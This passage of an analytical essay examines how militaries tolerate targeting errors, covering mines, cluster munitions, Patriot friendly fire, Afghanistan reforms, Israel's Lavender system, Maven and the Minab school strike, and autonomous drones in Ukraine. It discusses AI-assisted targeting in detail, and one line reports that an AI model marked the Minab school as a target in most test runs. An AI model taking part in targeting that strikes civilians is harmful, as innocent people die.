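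American policy on where commanders may use mines has changed repeatedly, but policy on how long the mines may last has changed much less. The Obama administration barred antipersonnel mines outside the Korean peninsula. President Trump cancelled that policy in 2020, and the White House said the policy could put American forces at a "severe disadvantage". The Biden administration restored the restriction in 2022, and Trump has since rescinded it again.

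The Department of War's December 2025 memorandum sets no geographic limits on mine use and lets senior regional commanders authorize mines in major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances. Every mine must still self-destruct within 30 days and have a backup that deactivates it. Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered a review to recommend a new policy within 90 days and kept these interim rules in force until he signs one. The Landmine Monitor, quoted in Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026), reports visual evidence that US forces may have dropped antivehicle mines in or near populated areas of Iran in March 2026.

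The self-destruct limit that the United States kept also suits an army on the move. In 2002, the US General Accounting Office reported that some American commanders in the 1991 Gulf War had been reluctant to use mines, partly for fear of slowing or killing their own troops. A mine that destroys itself within a month reduces that danger. It is much less suitable for a border force, which would have to replace the whole minefield about twelve times a year. According to an analysis on ReliefWeb, self-destructing mines are ill-suited to border defence, and some will fail to self-destruct while others will go off at unpredictable times. The US military therefore kept a humanitarian standard that hardly restricted it and dropped one that took away a tactical option.

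### Cluster munitions and the 1 per cent rule

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters smaller explosives, called submunitions, over an area. Some fail to explode on landing and then behave much like mines. The failure rate, or dud rate, measures reliability, and the military has its own reasons to want it low. A dud doesn't hurt the enemy, and it may kill friendly troops who advance over the same ground, as American duds did in the 1991 Gulf War.

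In 2001, Defense Secretary William Cohen told the US services that future submunitions should work at least 99 per cent of the time. Robert Gates, a later defense secretary, went further in June 2008 by barring American forces from using, after 2018, any cluster munition that left more than 1 per cent of its submunitions unexploded. In the same policy, Gates defended cluster munitions on the grounds that a single large bomb could sometimes kill more civilians than one of them would, for example if an enemy had put a military target on the roof of an occupied building.

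The rule was demanding. The M26 rocket, a mainstay of the American stockpile, carried 644 submunitions, and the Pentagon told Congress in 2000 that about 16 per cent of them failed. One launcher could fire 12 rockets carrying 7,728 submunitions, which would leave more than 1,200 duds at a 16 per cent failure rate and about 77 at 1 per cent. Within the ten years, the Army developed one substitute, a rocket warhead full of tungsten fragments that leaves no explosive submunitions behind, but it had no adequate replacement for its cluster artillery shells.

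In November 2017, about a year before the deadline, Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan abandoned it and set no new one. The services could keep the old munitions until they had enough safer ones, and commanders could approve the use of the old ones. The Pentagon considered the weapons too valuable against large enemy forces to give up before replacements were ready. New purchases still had to meet the 1 per cent standard or include features that reduce the danger from duds.

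The department thus kept a standard for weapons it might buy later and waived it for those it would need in a war that year. An accuracy standard for AI-based weapons could likewise be waived if the safer version arrived late, particularly if the military that set the standard also had the power to suspend it. The rule still helped, because it gave developers a reason to produce the tungsten warhead.

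Published dud rates are also open to some doubt. When the United States began sending cluster shells to Ukraine in July 2023, the Pentagon said that their dud rate was no higher than 2.35 per cent. In a 2000 report, it had put the rate for artillery submunitions at about 14 per cent. Different production lots and test methods could account for part of the gap. Soft ground and vegetation also produce more duds than a hard, flat range. Testers will have more trouble agreeing on how often software recognized a lawful target, because that is harder to judge than whether a submunition exploded.

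### The exemption for target-detecting weapons

Most states chose a ban. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which the United States has not joined and which Lithuania left in March 2025, prohibits these weapons whatever their dud rate. But it doesn't count a munition as a cluster munition if it has all of the following features:

- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
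- Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
- Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
- Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

Two European artillery shells, the German SMArt 155 and the French-Swedish BONUS, meet these conditions. Each releases two submunitions that spin as they fall and scan the ground for the signature of an armoured vehicle. If a submunition finds one, it fires a metal slug into the vehicle; otherwise it is supposed to destroy itself. Nobody approves the particular vehicle, so these are autonomous weapons in the sense that they select and attack targets after activation. The convention therefore already exempts a kind of autonomous weapon from a ban without requiring any rate of correct identification.

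A submunition designed to engage a single object satisfies the third condition even if it sometimes mistakes a bus for an armoured carrier. The other conditions limit the damage. A shell with two submunitions can attack at most two vehicles, however inaccurate its software is, and can leave at most two duds. An M26 rocket that met the 1 per cent rule would leave about six.

Limits of this kind are easy to apply to AI-based weapons, because an inspector can count warheads without knowing how a neural network works. But they apply to each munition separately, so an army that fires 1,000 shells with the same flaw can still attack up to 2,000 wrong vehicles. United Nations records include a draft CCW protocol on cluster munitions, which states failed to adopt in 2011. Under it, munitions that met the description in a technical annex would have been exempt, and states would have been asked to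 keep unexploded ordnance from them as low as possible.

### Patriot in Iraq

Most victims of mines and duds may be people with no connection to the army that used the weapons. The American Patriot air-defence system, by contrast, killed friendly aircrew in 2003, which gave its users a strong reason to count the errors and correct them.

Patriot's main task was to defend against ballistic missiles, and its crews engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory committee, counted eight of these engagements as successes and one as a probable success. Patriots also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people, and in a third incident an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

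The board put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to one, although 41,000 sorties and nine missiles make it nearly 4,600 to one. The two shootdowns amount to only one for every 20,500 sorties, and with about 60 batteries operating, there were millions of chances to misidentify an aircraft. But if the batteries fired at nine missiles and two aircraft, nearly one target in five was friendly.

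The first aircraft was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. As it began its descent, Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the classification criteria programmed into Patriot were very broad because they were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. British investigators thought the criteria should have been much tighter and should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. They identified the broad criteria as a contributory cause of the accident, which killed two people.

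The inquiry named seven other factors. The Tornado's identification system, which should have answered the battery's electronic challenge, had a fault that its crew didn't know about. The battery hadn't loaded the codes for a second, simpler identification signal. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew saw less of the surrounding air traffic. Patriot crews also learned a doctrine of reacting quickly, engaging early and trusting the system. The battery's crew had about one minute to decide, and if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

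A delay would have been dangerous if the object really had been a missile aimed at the battery. The crew followed the rules of engagement. In *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), American officials put more emphasis on the aircraft, attributing the misidentification to its transponder. Both explanations can be true, because the broad criteria became lethal to friendly aircraft only when one didn't answer the challenge.

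On 2 April, a Patriot shot down an American F/A-18 returning from bombing Baghdad. According to CNA (2018), a research organization that analyses military operations, an early-warning aircraft had already reported the jet as friendly. The Patriot system labelled it unknown, then classified it as a ballistic missile that would land in the area the battery was defending. Without examining the track, the operator switched the firing units to "operate" mode, which was in effect the decision to fire because the system launched automatically a few seconds later.

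The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted identification system had performed very poorly, and that this had been apparent in many training exercises. It was puzzled that a proper fix had never attracted enough support. The military went to war with a fault it knew about, even though the likely victims were its own pilots, which counts against the argument that militaries reliably correct errors that threaten their own people. Militaries can apparently leave a rare failure in an otherwise working system uncorrected for years, even if each occurrence means the loss of an aircraft and its crew.

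After the war, the board recommended more operator control and new software, displays and training. The British commander who reviewed the inquiry called for a check of every aircraft's identification signal after take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of failure. Seventeen years after the shootdown, according to Brookings, Patriot crews could engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, to reduce friendly fire. They could use either mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, but typically chose automatic.

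A rule that requires manual control for aircraft won't protect an aircraft that the software misclassifies as a missile, unless the crew notices the mistake. The computer had made this error with both aircraft, classifying the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Protecting aircraft in such cases depends on better identification signals and communications.

Friendly fire has also continued. Toropin (2026) reports in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* that Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026, and that one American aircraft brought down another, an F-16, that December. He doesn't attribute any of these losses to automation.

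The 2003 incidents are a fairly good guide to the risks of AI-based weapons, which would also combine computer classification, operators who trust it and a scarcity of real targets. But the newer systems are harder to correct. People had written Patriot's criteria, so investigators could read them and conclude that they were too broad. If a neural network had learned the criteria from examples, investigators might have been able to determine only that it had classified a descending Tornado as a missile.

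### Afghanistan after 2009

The international force in Afghanistan set out to make fewer mistakes about civilians while still fighting. In May 2009, an incident at Bala Balouk killed at least 26 civilians by American estimates. General Stanley McChrystal, who took command of the force soon afterwards, believed that civilian deaths were undermining the mission. In terms of the threshold formula, he judged L to be larger than his predecessors had assumed.

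According to CNA, planners began looking for risks to civilians before an operation and placed snipers in advance, so that troops would have less need to call for artillery or bombs. Intelligence staff spent more time establishing the pattern of normal daily life in an area, which made it easier to tell a farmer's routine from preparations for an attack. These changes let forces make more decisions ahead of time instead of under the pressure of combat. Civilian casualties caused by the force fell over time, with "no apparent cost to mission effectiveness" and no apparent rise in friendly casualties. In some settings, missions became more effective.

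This is the best evidence from a real campaign that greater care need not weaken a military, but it compares two periods between which the war changed. The number of American troops in Afghanistan roughly tripled between early 2009 and late 2010, which could have affected both civilian harm and the success of missions. Analysts also found no military disadvantage in the data they had, but they could have missed a small or delayed one.

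Besides raising the strike threshold, the reforms had forces watch a village for longer. This improves the evidence, so a commander can reduce both kinds of error instead of trading one for the other. The Afghan result is therefore weak evidence about the drawbacks of a stricter threshold when there is no time to gather more information. For an AI-based weapon, it supports spending on better data and earlier planning more clearly than it supports any particular software setting.

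Better equipment alone didn't produce the improvement. CNA cites a study of Afghanistan in which the rate of civilian casualty incidents was ten times as high for drones as for crewed aircraft, despite the drones' high-resolution cameras and small warheads. CNA blames the way people used the drones, including a complex chain of command and poor information sharing. In February 2010, analysts watching a drone feed in Uruzgan told the drone's crew that children were present, but the troops who decided to strike never heard this. The strike caused 23 civilian casualties. A more accurate detector would not have helped, because the analysts had already correctly identified the children.

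The US military passed these lessons on through a handbook on reducing civilian casualties, which it issued to every soldier it deployed to Afghanistan. It also applied the Afghan practices from the start of its campaign against Islamic State. That commitment has since weakened. *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026) reports that no American delegation attended a September 2026 meeting at NATO headquarters of a civilian protection group that the United States had co-founded.

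Soldiers on the ground could be wrong even when they had a great deal of information. In August 2009, Ray Ramos was leading a US Army Ranger platoon in the mountains of Khost, twenty hours into a firefight. He recalls in *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) that radio intercepts suggested the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported enemy movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorized them to fire. They hit the wrong position and wounded two Rangers.

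Three reports that agree are strong evidence only if they are independent. Suppose that some figures are equally likely to be enemies or a friendly patrol, and that each report of enemies is four times as likely if they are enemies. Three independent reports would raise the probability of an enemy to 98 per cent. If the second and third only repeat an expectation that the first created, the probability stays at the 80 per cent reached after the first. This may have happened to Ramos's men, who were all expecting an attack. AI sensors trained on the same images can also share a mistake, and a system that treats their outputs as independent will then be overconfident.

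Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. But he opposes letting a machine make the final decision in close ground combat, where someone in a window may be hanging out washing or preparing to shoot. He is more open to autonomous weapons in the air or on the open ocean. CNA draws a different lesson from similar mistakes, such as a 2011 attack on girls cutting grass with sickles, whom soldiers had taken for armed men. It argues that having a person at the trigger doesn't guarantee a good result and that safeguards should cover the whole targeting process.

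A single shooting can't settle that disagreement, and human judgment failed in Ramos's own case. CNA proposes comparing how often autonomous and other weapons attack the wrong people. It suggests that if autonomous weapons did better, using them might count as one of the feasible precautions that the law of war requires.

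## AI-suggested targets in Gaza and Iran

CNA's proposed comparison would require counts of the people wrongly attacked with each kind of weapon. Neither Israel nor the United States has published such a count for the recent wars in which its forces used software to propose targets. Israeli intelligence officers said a system called Lavender listed people to kill in Gaza. American planners used Maven to assemble and rank targets in Iran, and one of the places American forces struck was a school.

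People approved the strikes in both wars, so neither war shows how an autonomous weapon performs after release. Both are evidence of how many wrong names or addresses a command will tolerate and how much checking it does in a hurry. Those habits would matter just as much if the same command had to choose the strike threshold of an autonomous weapon. Approval can also become so perfunctory that the two types of system hardly differ, because if an officer approves everything the software proposes, the same people would be killed without the officer.

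### How Lavender made its list

Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for *‘Lavender’*, an article in the linked Israeli publications +972 and Local Call. All six had served in the war that followed Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023 and had first-hand experience of using AI to generate targets. They said that an AI system called Lavender analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million inhabitants. It rated almost everyone from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller group.

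Developers gave the software records of known members. It learned which features they had in common and searched for those features in everybody else. The commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, had described a machine of this kind in a 2021 book. His examples of suspicious features included sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months. He also complained of a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets.

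The sources said that in earlier wars the army had kept the category of "human target" for senior commanders. The category allowed the army to bomb someone at home even with civilians present, and officers had to build each case by hand. After 7 October the army extended it to every member of the two armed wings, whatever their rank. Officers could not document nearly that many people by hand, so the army turned to Lavender.

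One officer said that the system produced 37,000 potential targets at its peak, but that the total changed with the rating the army required to count someone as a Hamas operative. When the required rating was low, the system listed police officers and civil defence workers. The officer thought it would be a shame to waste bombs on them, since they helped the Hamas government but did not really endanger soldiers.

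He objects to the price of the bomb, not to the harm to the policeman, as the threshold formula predicts for a military that counts only its own losses.

Demand for targets created the opposite pressure. The same officer recalled superiors shouting at the staff to bring them more. Another source added about 1,200 people to a tracking system on his own initiative. A military could have a self-interested reason to do this, since using an idle aircraft takes less away from other missions. But by his account, the source did it because the number of attacks had fallen, so he was treating attacks as the goal. Colombian officers who competed on body counts had a similar incentive, although the soldiers there knew their victims were civilians.

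### What the 10 per cent measures

About two weeks into the war, according to Abraham's sources, intelligence staff checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had flagged. The staff judged 90 per cent of the sample to be affiliated with Hamas, and the army then approved sweeping use of the lists. The often-quoted error rate of 10 per cent is the rest of that sample. It is the share of flagged people who were wrongly identified, which is exactly the figure a commander would need. It does not measure how many real members Lavender missed.

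Multiplying 10 per cent by 37,000 gives 3,700 people wrongly marked. This is a rough estimate because it assumes that the sample represents the whole list at its longest. If the staff checked 300 names, the margin of sampling error would be about 3.4 percentage points either way. A bigger problem is that names added by lowering the threshold are more likely to be wrong than the average name already on the list. The last row of the table uses invented numbers to show how much this could matter.

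| Assumption | People wrongly marked among 37,000 |
|---|---|
| The 10 per cent applies to the whole list | 3,700 |
| The same, allowing for chance in a sample of 300 | About 2,400 to 5,000 |
| The first 20,000 names are 90 per cent right, and 17,000 added later are 60 per cent right | 8,800 |

In the last case, nearly a quarter of the list is wrong, even though the staff did the sample check honestly at the time. Abraham's sources do not say what the threshold was on the day of the check.

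The size of the list is a reason for doubt. If 90 per cent of the 37,000 people on it were members, Lavender had identified 33,300 members. Israeli officials commonly put Hamas at about 30,000 fighters when the war began, and Islamic Jihad had several thousand more. If the two groups had 35,000 members combined, Lavender would have had to identify 95 per cent of them while they were trying to hide. That is possible, but much better than one would expect. A looser definition of membership would explain the result more easily.

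One source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender was bothered that the team had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. If the people who checked the sample used the term just as loosely, they would have counted a civil defence worker as a correct identification. The legal test, by contrast, is whether someone is a fighter or is taking a direct part in the fighting.

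Lavender made other mistakes because it relied on phones and records. The officers said it sometimes flagged militants' relatives, people who shared a name and nickname with a militant, and people using a phone that a militant had once owned. People in a war zone lose phones and pass them on, so this last error probably became more common after the check.

Lavender would still look excellent by the measures software companies like to quote. Wrongly marking 3,700 people out of more than two million non-members is a false alarm rate of about 0.16 per cent, close to the 0.18 per cent in the American search for al-Qaeda couriers.

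The 37,000 were potential targets, so the figure of 3,700 also isn't a count of deaths. Nobody outside the Israeli military knows how many of the 37,000 it attacked because of Lavender, or how many wrong names somebody removed before an attack.

### Twenty seconds and twenty civilians

The sources said that almost no one was responsible for removing wrong names when the targets were junior militants. After the sample check, the army told officers to treat Lavender's output essentially as an order, without looking at the underlying intelligence. One officer, who spent about 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day, said he had "zero added value as a human", apart from being a stamp of approval. The only required check was that the person was a man. The armed wings have no women in their ranks, so a woman's voice on the phone meant that Lavender's output was wrong.

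The officers were following instructions, so this isn't automation bias in the sense of the West Point study. A shortage of time doesn't fully explain it either. At 20 seconds each, 37,000 reviews take about 206 hours of work. A hundred analysts working ten hours a day could have spent half an hour on every name and finished in less than three weeks. The army would have needed to find those analysts, and some targets would have moved in the meantime, but the extra staff could have made targeting a good deal more accurate.

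The Conversation describes two other systems that worked alongside Lavender. Habsora identifies buildings and facilities to bomb, and Where's Daddy? tracks people whom Lavender has marked and alerts the military when they come home, often to their families. This tracking added errors not counted in the 10 per cent error rate, because hours could pass between the alert and the bombing. One source said he had seen many attacks on houses where the target was no longer present.

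The army also set how many bystanders a strike could kill. According to the sources, it allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior militant in the first weeks of the war, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander. Before the war it had permitted none for junior militants. The attacker expects these deaths even if the target is correct, so they are not false positives. The rule of proportionality requires the attacker to weigh them against what killing that one man achieves.

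At those limits, permitted bystander deaths add far more to the civilian toll than misidentification does. Ten strikes on supposed junior militants would kill nine members of the armed wings, one misidentified man and up to 200 bystanders. Perfect identification would reduce civilian deaths from as many as 201 to 200. Many strikes must have killed fewer bystanders than the limits allowed, but even at two per strike, bystanders would outnumber misidentified men by 20 to one.

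Abraham's sources also said the army preferred cheaper, unguided bombs for junior militants. These bombs could bring down a whole building on its occupants. "You don't want to waste expensive bombs on unimportant people," one source explained, adding that the expensive bombs were scarce. Using the cheaper bombs encouraged a lower threshold for strikes and killed more neighbours.

One officer said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs, since the army feared a second war in the north. The sources also mentioned American pressure. If they are right, the army raised the threshold more because of these two concerns than because of the known error rate.

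### The denial and the later evidence

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this account in a statement that the Guardian printed in full. The IDF said it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It said the system the reporters described was simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence about members of armed groups, not a list of people approved for attack. It also said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the IDF's own further restrictions. The law treats members of organized armed groups and people who directly take part in hostilities as lawful targets, and the IDF said its legal policy on this had not changed during the war.

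On civilian deaths, the IDF said its procedures require it to assess the military advantage and expected harm for each target individually, not by category. It said it uses several methods to estimate the harm and doesn't carry out a strike if the harm would be excessive, which commanders judge by what they know beforehand, not by the outcome. It also said it tries to reduce harm to civilians as far as circumstances allow, and chooses munitions with the surroundings in mind. According to the IDF, unguided bombs are standard in developed militaries, its aircraft calculate the release point to drop them precisely, and the clear majority of the munitions it used were guided. It "outright" rejected the claim that it had any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes.

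Parts of the two accounts can both be true. A database that ranks people becomes a target list only if officers receive orders to use it as one, and directives can require an independent examination that a busy unit skips. But the accounts contradict each other on whether the software predicts who is a militant, and the evidence on that question favours Abraham. In February 2023 a colonel who led data science and AI in Unit 8200 told an audience at Tel Aviv University how the unit's software started with known members of a group, found people who resembled them, ranked the results and set a threshold. He said the unit had used it in the 2021 fighting in Gaza, and that people still made the decisions. The Guardian reported the talk about a week after Abraham's article appeared.

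A New York Times investigation in December 2024 also supported the reported limit on civilian deaths. Based on military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, it described an order of 7 October 2023 that let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. The IDF acknowledged that it had changed its rules of engagement after the Hamas attack but said it had continued to follow the law. American intelligence estimated in late 2023 that 40 to 45 per cent of the air-to-ground munitions Israel had used in Gaza were unguided, which is consistent with both the officers' account and the IDF's claim that most were guided.

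In August 2025, the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported on an Israeli military intelligence database that listed 47,653 people as active members of the two armed wings. It recorded about 8,900 of them as dead or probably dead by May 2025, when Gaza's health ministry had counted around 53,000 deaths. The IDF disputed the figures. The figures suggest that about one in six of the dead was a named fighter, but they cover every cause of death and omit fighters whom nobody identified, so they can't be used to calculate Lavender's error rate. If the armed wings had 47,653 members, finding 33,300 would mean finding 70 per cent of them, which is more plausible than 95 per cent. Any judgment of Lavender therefore depends heavily on who counts as a member.

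The six officers' accounts are still the only evidence for the sample check, the changing threshold and the 20-second reviews. Abraham did not publish the results of the check, and because the officers are anonymous, it is hard to know how much of the army each of them could see. Practices in October 2023 may have differed between targeting rooms. The Guardian's article on the same day used the same six accounts, which +972 had shared with it, as Fortune (2024) noted. However, the officers described work they had done themselves, some of which reflected badly on them, and later reports have mostly supported the claims that outsiders could test.

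If the officers are telling the truth, the Israeli army chose to tolerate errors. Its staff measured the error rate, and commanders who knew the result approved the lists anyway and dropped checks that might have lowered the rate. Pressure for speed helps to explain this choice, but ordinary mistakes explain very little of it. The tolerance seems to have applied mainly to low-ranking targets during the first weeks, so it is poor evidence of what the army would accept in a war it considered less urgent.

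### Maven and the school in Minab

In Iran, the suspected error concerned a building. Two Tomahawk missiles hit the school in Minab and its grounds on 28 February 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation based on interviews with officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry. The missiles were accurate. Human Rights Watch's *US/Israel* (2026) points out that the munitions directly hit separate buildings across the compound, which a missile with failed guidance would not do.

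Counts of the dead at Minab differ. Iranian state media reported 168. The Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet* (2026) reports that the London group Airwars has identified 157 people by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger, and puts the total between 157 and 168. In the latest official count, from September 2026, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran attributed at least 178 civilian deaths to two American strikes that day. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* places 22 of those deaths at a sports complex in Lamerd, which leaves at least 156 for Minab. US Central Command denies carrying out the Lamerd strike.

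People immediately suspected AI because reporters already knew that American forces were using Maven. This software, made by the American company Palantir, combines more than 150 kinds of data for planning strikes. Albergotti (2026) explains in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that Maven can suggest and rank targets, propose munitions, and use language models such as Anthropic's Claude to summarize documents. Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, said that a fixed site such as the compound in Minab would have come from a target list that people had compiled over decades.

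Those people had the wrong information about the school. The building had once belonged to the neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 the school was walled off from the base, with separate entrances, and that in 2018 it had brightly painted walls and a football pitch. The American target database still classified the building as a Guard facility. People briefed on the preliminary inquiry told The New York Times (2026) that the outdated data used for the missiles' coordinates came from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

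At least one analyst had noticed changes at the site and, according to Bloomberg's sources, logged them in 2019 in a system not connected to the main targeting database. An American official told the Associated Press that the analyst had identified the building as a school, but that the people who developed targets never learned of it.

Outdated satellite images may not fully explain the strike on the school. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* repeats a New York Times finding that targeting staff used images about seven years old that did not show the school. But the pitch and the painted walls already existed in early 2019, seven years before the strike, so either the images were older than that or someone mistook the school for part of a base.

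Nothing published suggests that Maven misrecognized the school in a picture, which is the kind of error that accuracy tests for targeting software measure. The wrong label was in the data before Maven processed it. In the Vals tests, Claude Opus 5.5 marked this same school as a target in most of its attempts. Albergotti is therefore too optimistic about today's models in concluding that AI would probably have avoided the mistake, since an internet search or a comparison of old and new images could have revealed the school.

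Software may still have contributed by making people less careful. Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Nobody has explained why they expected this. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. If the staff assumed the data were sound because Maven gave no warning, they made the same mistake as the people in Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's flight simulation.

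*US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) describes a July 2026 CNN report in which three sources said that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. The alerts were built into the Pentagon's platform for developing targets. In Bloomberg's account, by contrast, people trusted software that gave no warning. Both accounts could be true if the alerts appeared in one program and the planners who chose the first day's targets worked in another. The remedies would differ, because more alerts would help staff who never received one but would not stop a command from dismissing them.

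After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg. It has already caught some anomalies. The company was able to add it within months, which suggests that cost and technical difficulty weren't the main reasons it was missing before.

### Speed without a moving target

The Trump administration wanted a strike large enough to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, which left less time to complete the target list. People involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that Maven reduced much of the work on such lists to several minutes, from hours in earlier conflicts. No one on the Pentagon's civilian protection staff, which Hegseth had cut severely, reviewed the site.

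The usual military argument for haste is weak here, because a building can't move while analysts recheck it, and the United States chose the day the war began. Analysts could have checked the site weeks earlier. If rechecking took an hour per target, 100 people could have rechecked 1,000 targets in one ten-hour day. Surprise mattered for ships, missile launchers and commanders, so a planner might reasonably have struck those first, but that was also a reason to leave an unverified building until the second day.

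Reuters' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports the mission's finding that the United States acted on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, without adequately verifying it. On this account, the attackers had a reason to act quickly, because the commander could have left. Bloomberg's sources describe a facility on a target list and mention no commander. The facility's old label and the new intelligence could each have made the other seem more credible, but the published accounts don't show whether they did.

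The mission concluded that the school was the intended point of impact and that the failure to verify went beyond negligence. In its view, American forces acted recklessly, knowing there was a substantial risk that they were striking a civilian object. It called the strike an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. The White House and the State Department rejected the findings and attacked the credibility of the Human Rights Council, which had set up the mission.

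A stricter strike threshold would probably not have saved the school. The database listed it as a military site, so the estimated probability that it was a lawful target would have been high, and an officer who demanded 95 per cent certainty could have approved the strike in good faith. The process lacked a rule that a classification nobody has checked for several years no longer counts as strong evidence.

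For the same reason, we can't tell from one terrible strike how many errors the planners would accept. Even if 999 in every 1,000 entries on the list were correct, which is far better than anyone reports for Lavender, the chance of at least one wrong target in the first 1,000 would be 63 per cent. 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), citing The Atlantic, reports that the Pentagon said it hit 13,000 targets in the first weeks. At that rate, about 13 of them would have been wrong.

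Most of the evidence on Minab points to an ordinary failure in which nobody corrected a database and, under pressure for speed, every later check missed the error. The reported warnings may point to a deliberate choice. If senior officers knew that much of the intelligence was years out of date and went ahead to save time, they chose to accept an unknown number of wrong targets, even though nobody set a percentage.

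The Pentagon could resolve much of this by releasing its report on the Iran school strike. Officials told Bloomberg in September that the inquiry had been nearly complete for several months. Hegseth's advisers then indicated they wanted to hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. By 22 November the department still had not given a cause for the strike. After an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the department took responsibility in less than a month. Members of Congress have put provisions in both chambers' draft defence bills to force the report's release.

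The United States also hasn't disclosed how many other targets in Iran rested on intelligence of the same age, or how many it has since found to be wrong. Amnesty International USA complained in June that there was no further information on whether AI had helped choose the target. According to Amnesty, Anthropic's chief executive had said he didn't know if or how the military had used the company's software to select targets in Iran. The Pentagon hasn't said who saw the alerts about old data, or whether anyone with the authority to delay the strike decided to ignore them.

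## Weapons that choose their own targets in Ukraine

Analysts could have rechecked the school in Minab weeks before the attack, but a drone pilot in Ukraine may lose the video feed seconds before impact. Most small attack drones there send video to a pilot and receive steering commands by radio. Jammers drown out those signals, often close to the vehicles and trenches most worth attacking, and hills can block them when a drone flies low. An ordinary drone usually misses once its pilot loses contact, but one that can recognize a tank through its own camera can still hit it.

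The equipment is cheap compared with the drones it saves. If a $500 drone hits its target 15 per cent of the time, each hit costs about $3,300 in drones. A $200 onboard computer pays for itself once it raises the hit rate to 21 per cent. At 75 per cent, each hit costs about $930 with the computer included.

Jamming has also changed the long-range drones that Russia sends against Kyiv. *Scutul electronic al Ucrainei, pus la încercare de noile tehnologii rusești* (Dima, 2026) reports that Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's president, estimates that jamming diverted about 40 per cent of the drones that attacked the capital in early autumn 2026. Russia then let operators steer the drones by radio, and in October the drones hit bridges and warehouses. Ukraine responded by jamming the radio links. Fakty ICTV reports that, according to Beskrestnov, Russia's next step is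 an optical navigation system called Susanin, which jamming doesn't affect but which is still imprecise.

A weapon can navigate by camera without choosing its own target. The Molfar Intelligence Institute, a Ukrainian research group, points out that American Tomahawk missiles were already matching images of the ground in the 1980s. People chose those missiles' targets.

### Locking on and searching

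With a lock-on system, the pilot marks a vehicle on the screen and software steers the drone into it, even if the pilot's link to the drone then fails. Ukrainian companies such as NORDA Dynamics and The Fourth Law sell modules that do this. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, notes that until recently neither side had used machine vision at scale for anything beyond lock-on. Because a person selects the target, a lock-on drone isn't an autonomous weapon. It can still hit the wrong thing if the pilot misjudges the target or the software loses track of it.

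People give a searching drone an area and the kinds of object to look for, and the software chooses among whatever it finds. Beskrestnov told Novyny.LIVE that a Russian drone can be set to find a railway line, follow it until it detects a train, and attack the locomotive. It can also look for warehouses, which it recognizes partly by the lorries parked nearby.

A drone that searches a larger area is likely to pass more civilian vehicles, which makes it more likely to mistake one for a target. If the software makes this mistake with one civilian vehicle in 1,000, a drone that passes 20 of them has a 2 per cent chance of making at least one mistake, and a drone that passes 2,000 has an 86 per cent chance.

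Ukraine also has searching weapons. In 2023 New Scientist reported that the Saker Scout, a Ukrainian drone, could find and attack 64 types of Russian military object by itself, and that its developers said it had done so on a small scale. Former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov told The New York Times in July 2026 that Ukraine's armed forces were testing systems that select their own targets in Russian-occupied Crimea. Ukraine also has automatic gun turrets that use computer vision to shoot down drones, according to Adevărul's *Rusia folosește tot mai mult inteligența artificială în războiul cu drone*. A turret that fires only at drones poses much less danger to civilians than a drone looking for vehicles, although it might shoot down a friendly drone.

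A list of 64 target types limits what a weapon will attack, but the list can be replaced. Russia and Ukraine are both parties to Additional Protocol I, so whoever draws up the list and chooses the search area has a duty to verify targets.

### What the hit rates measure

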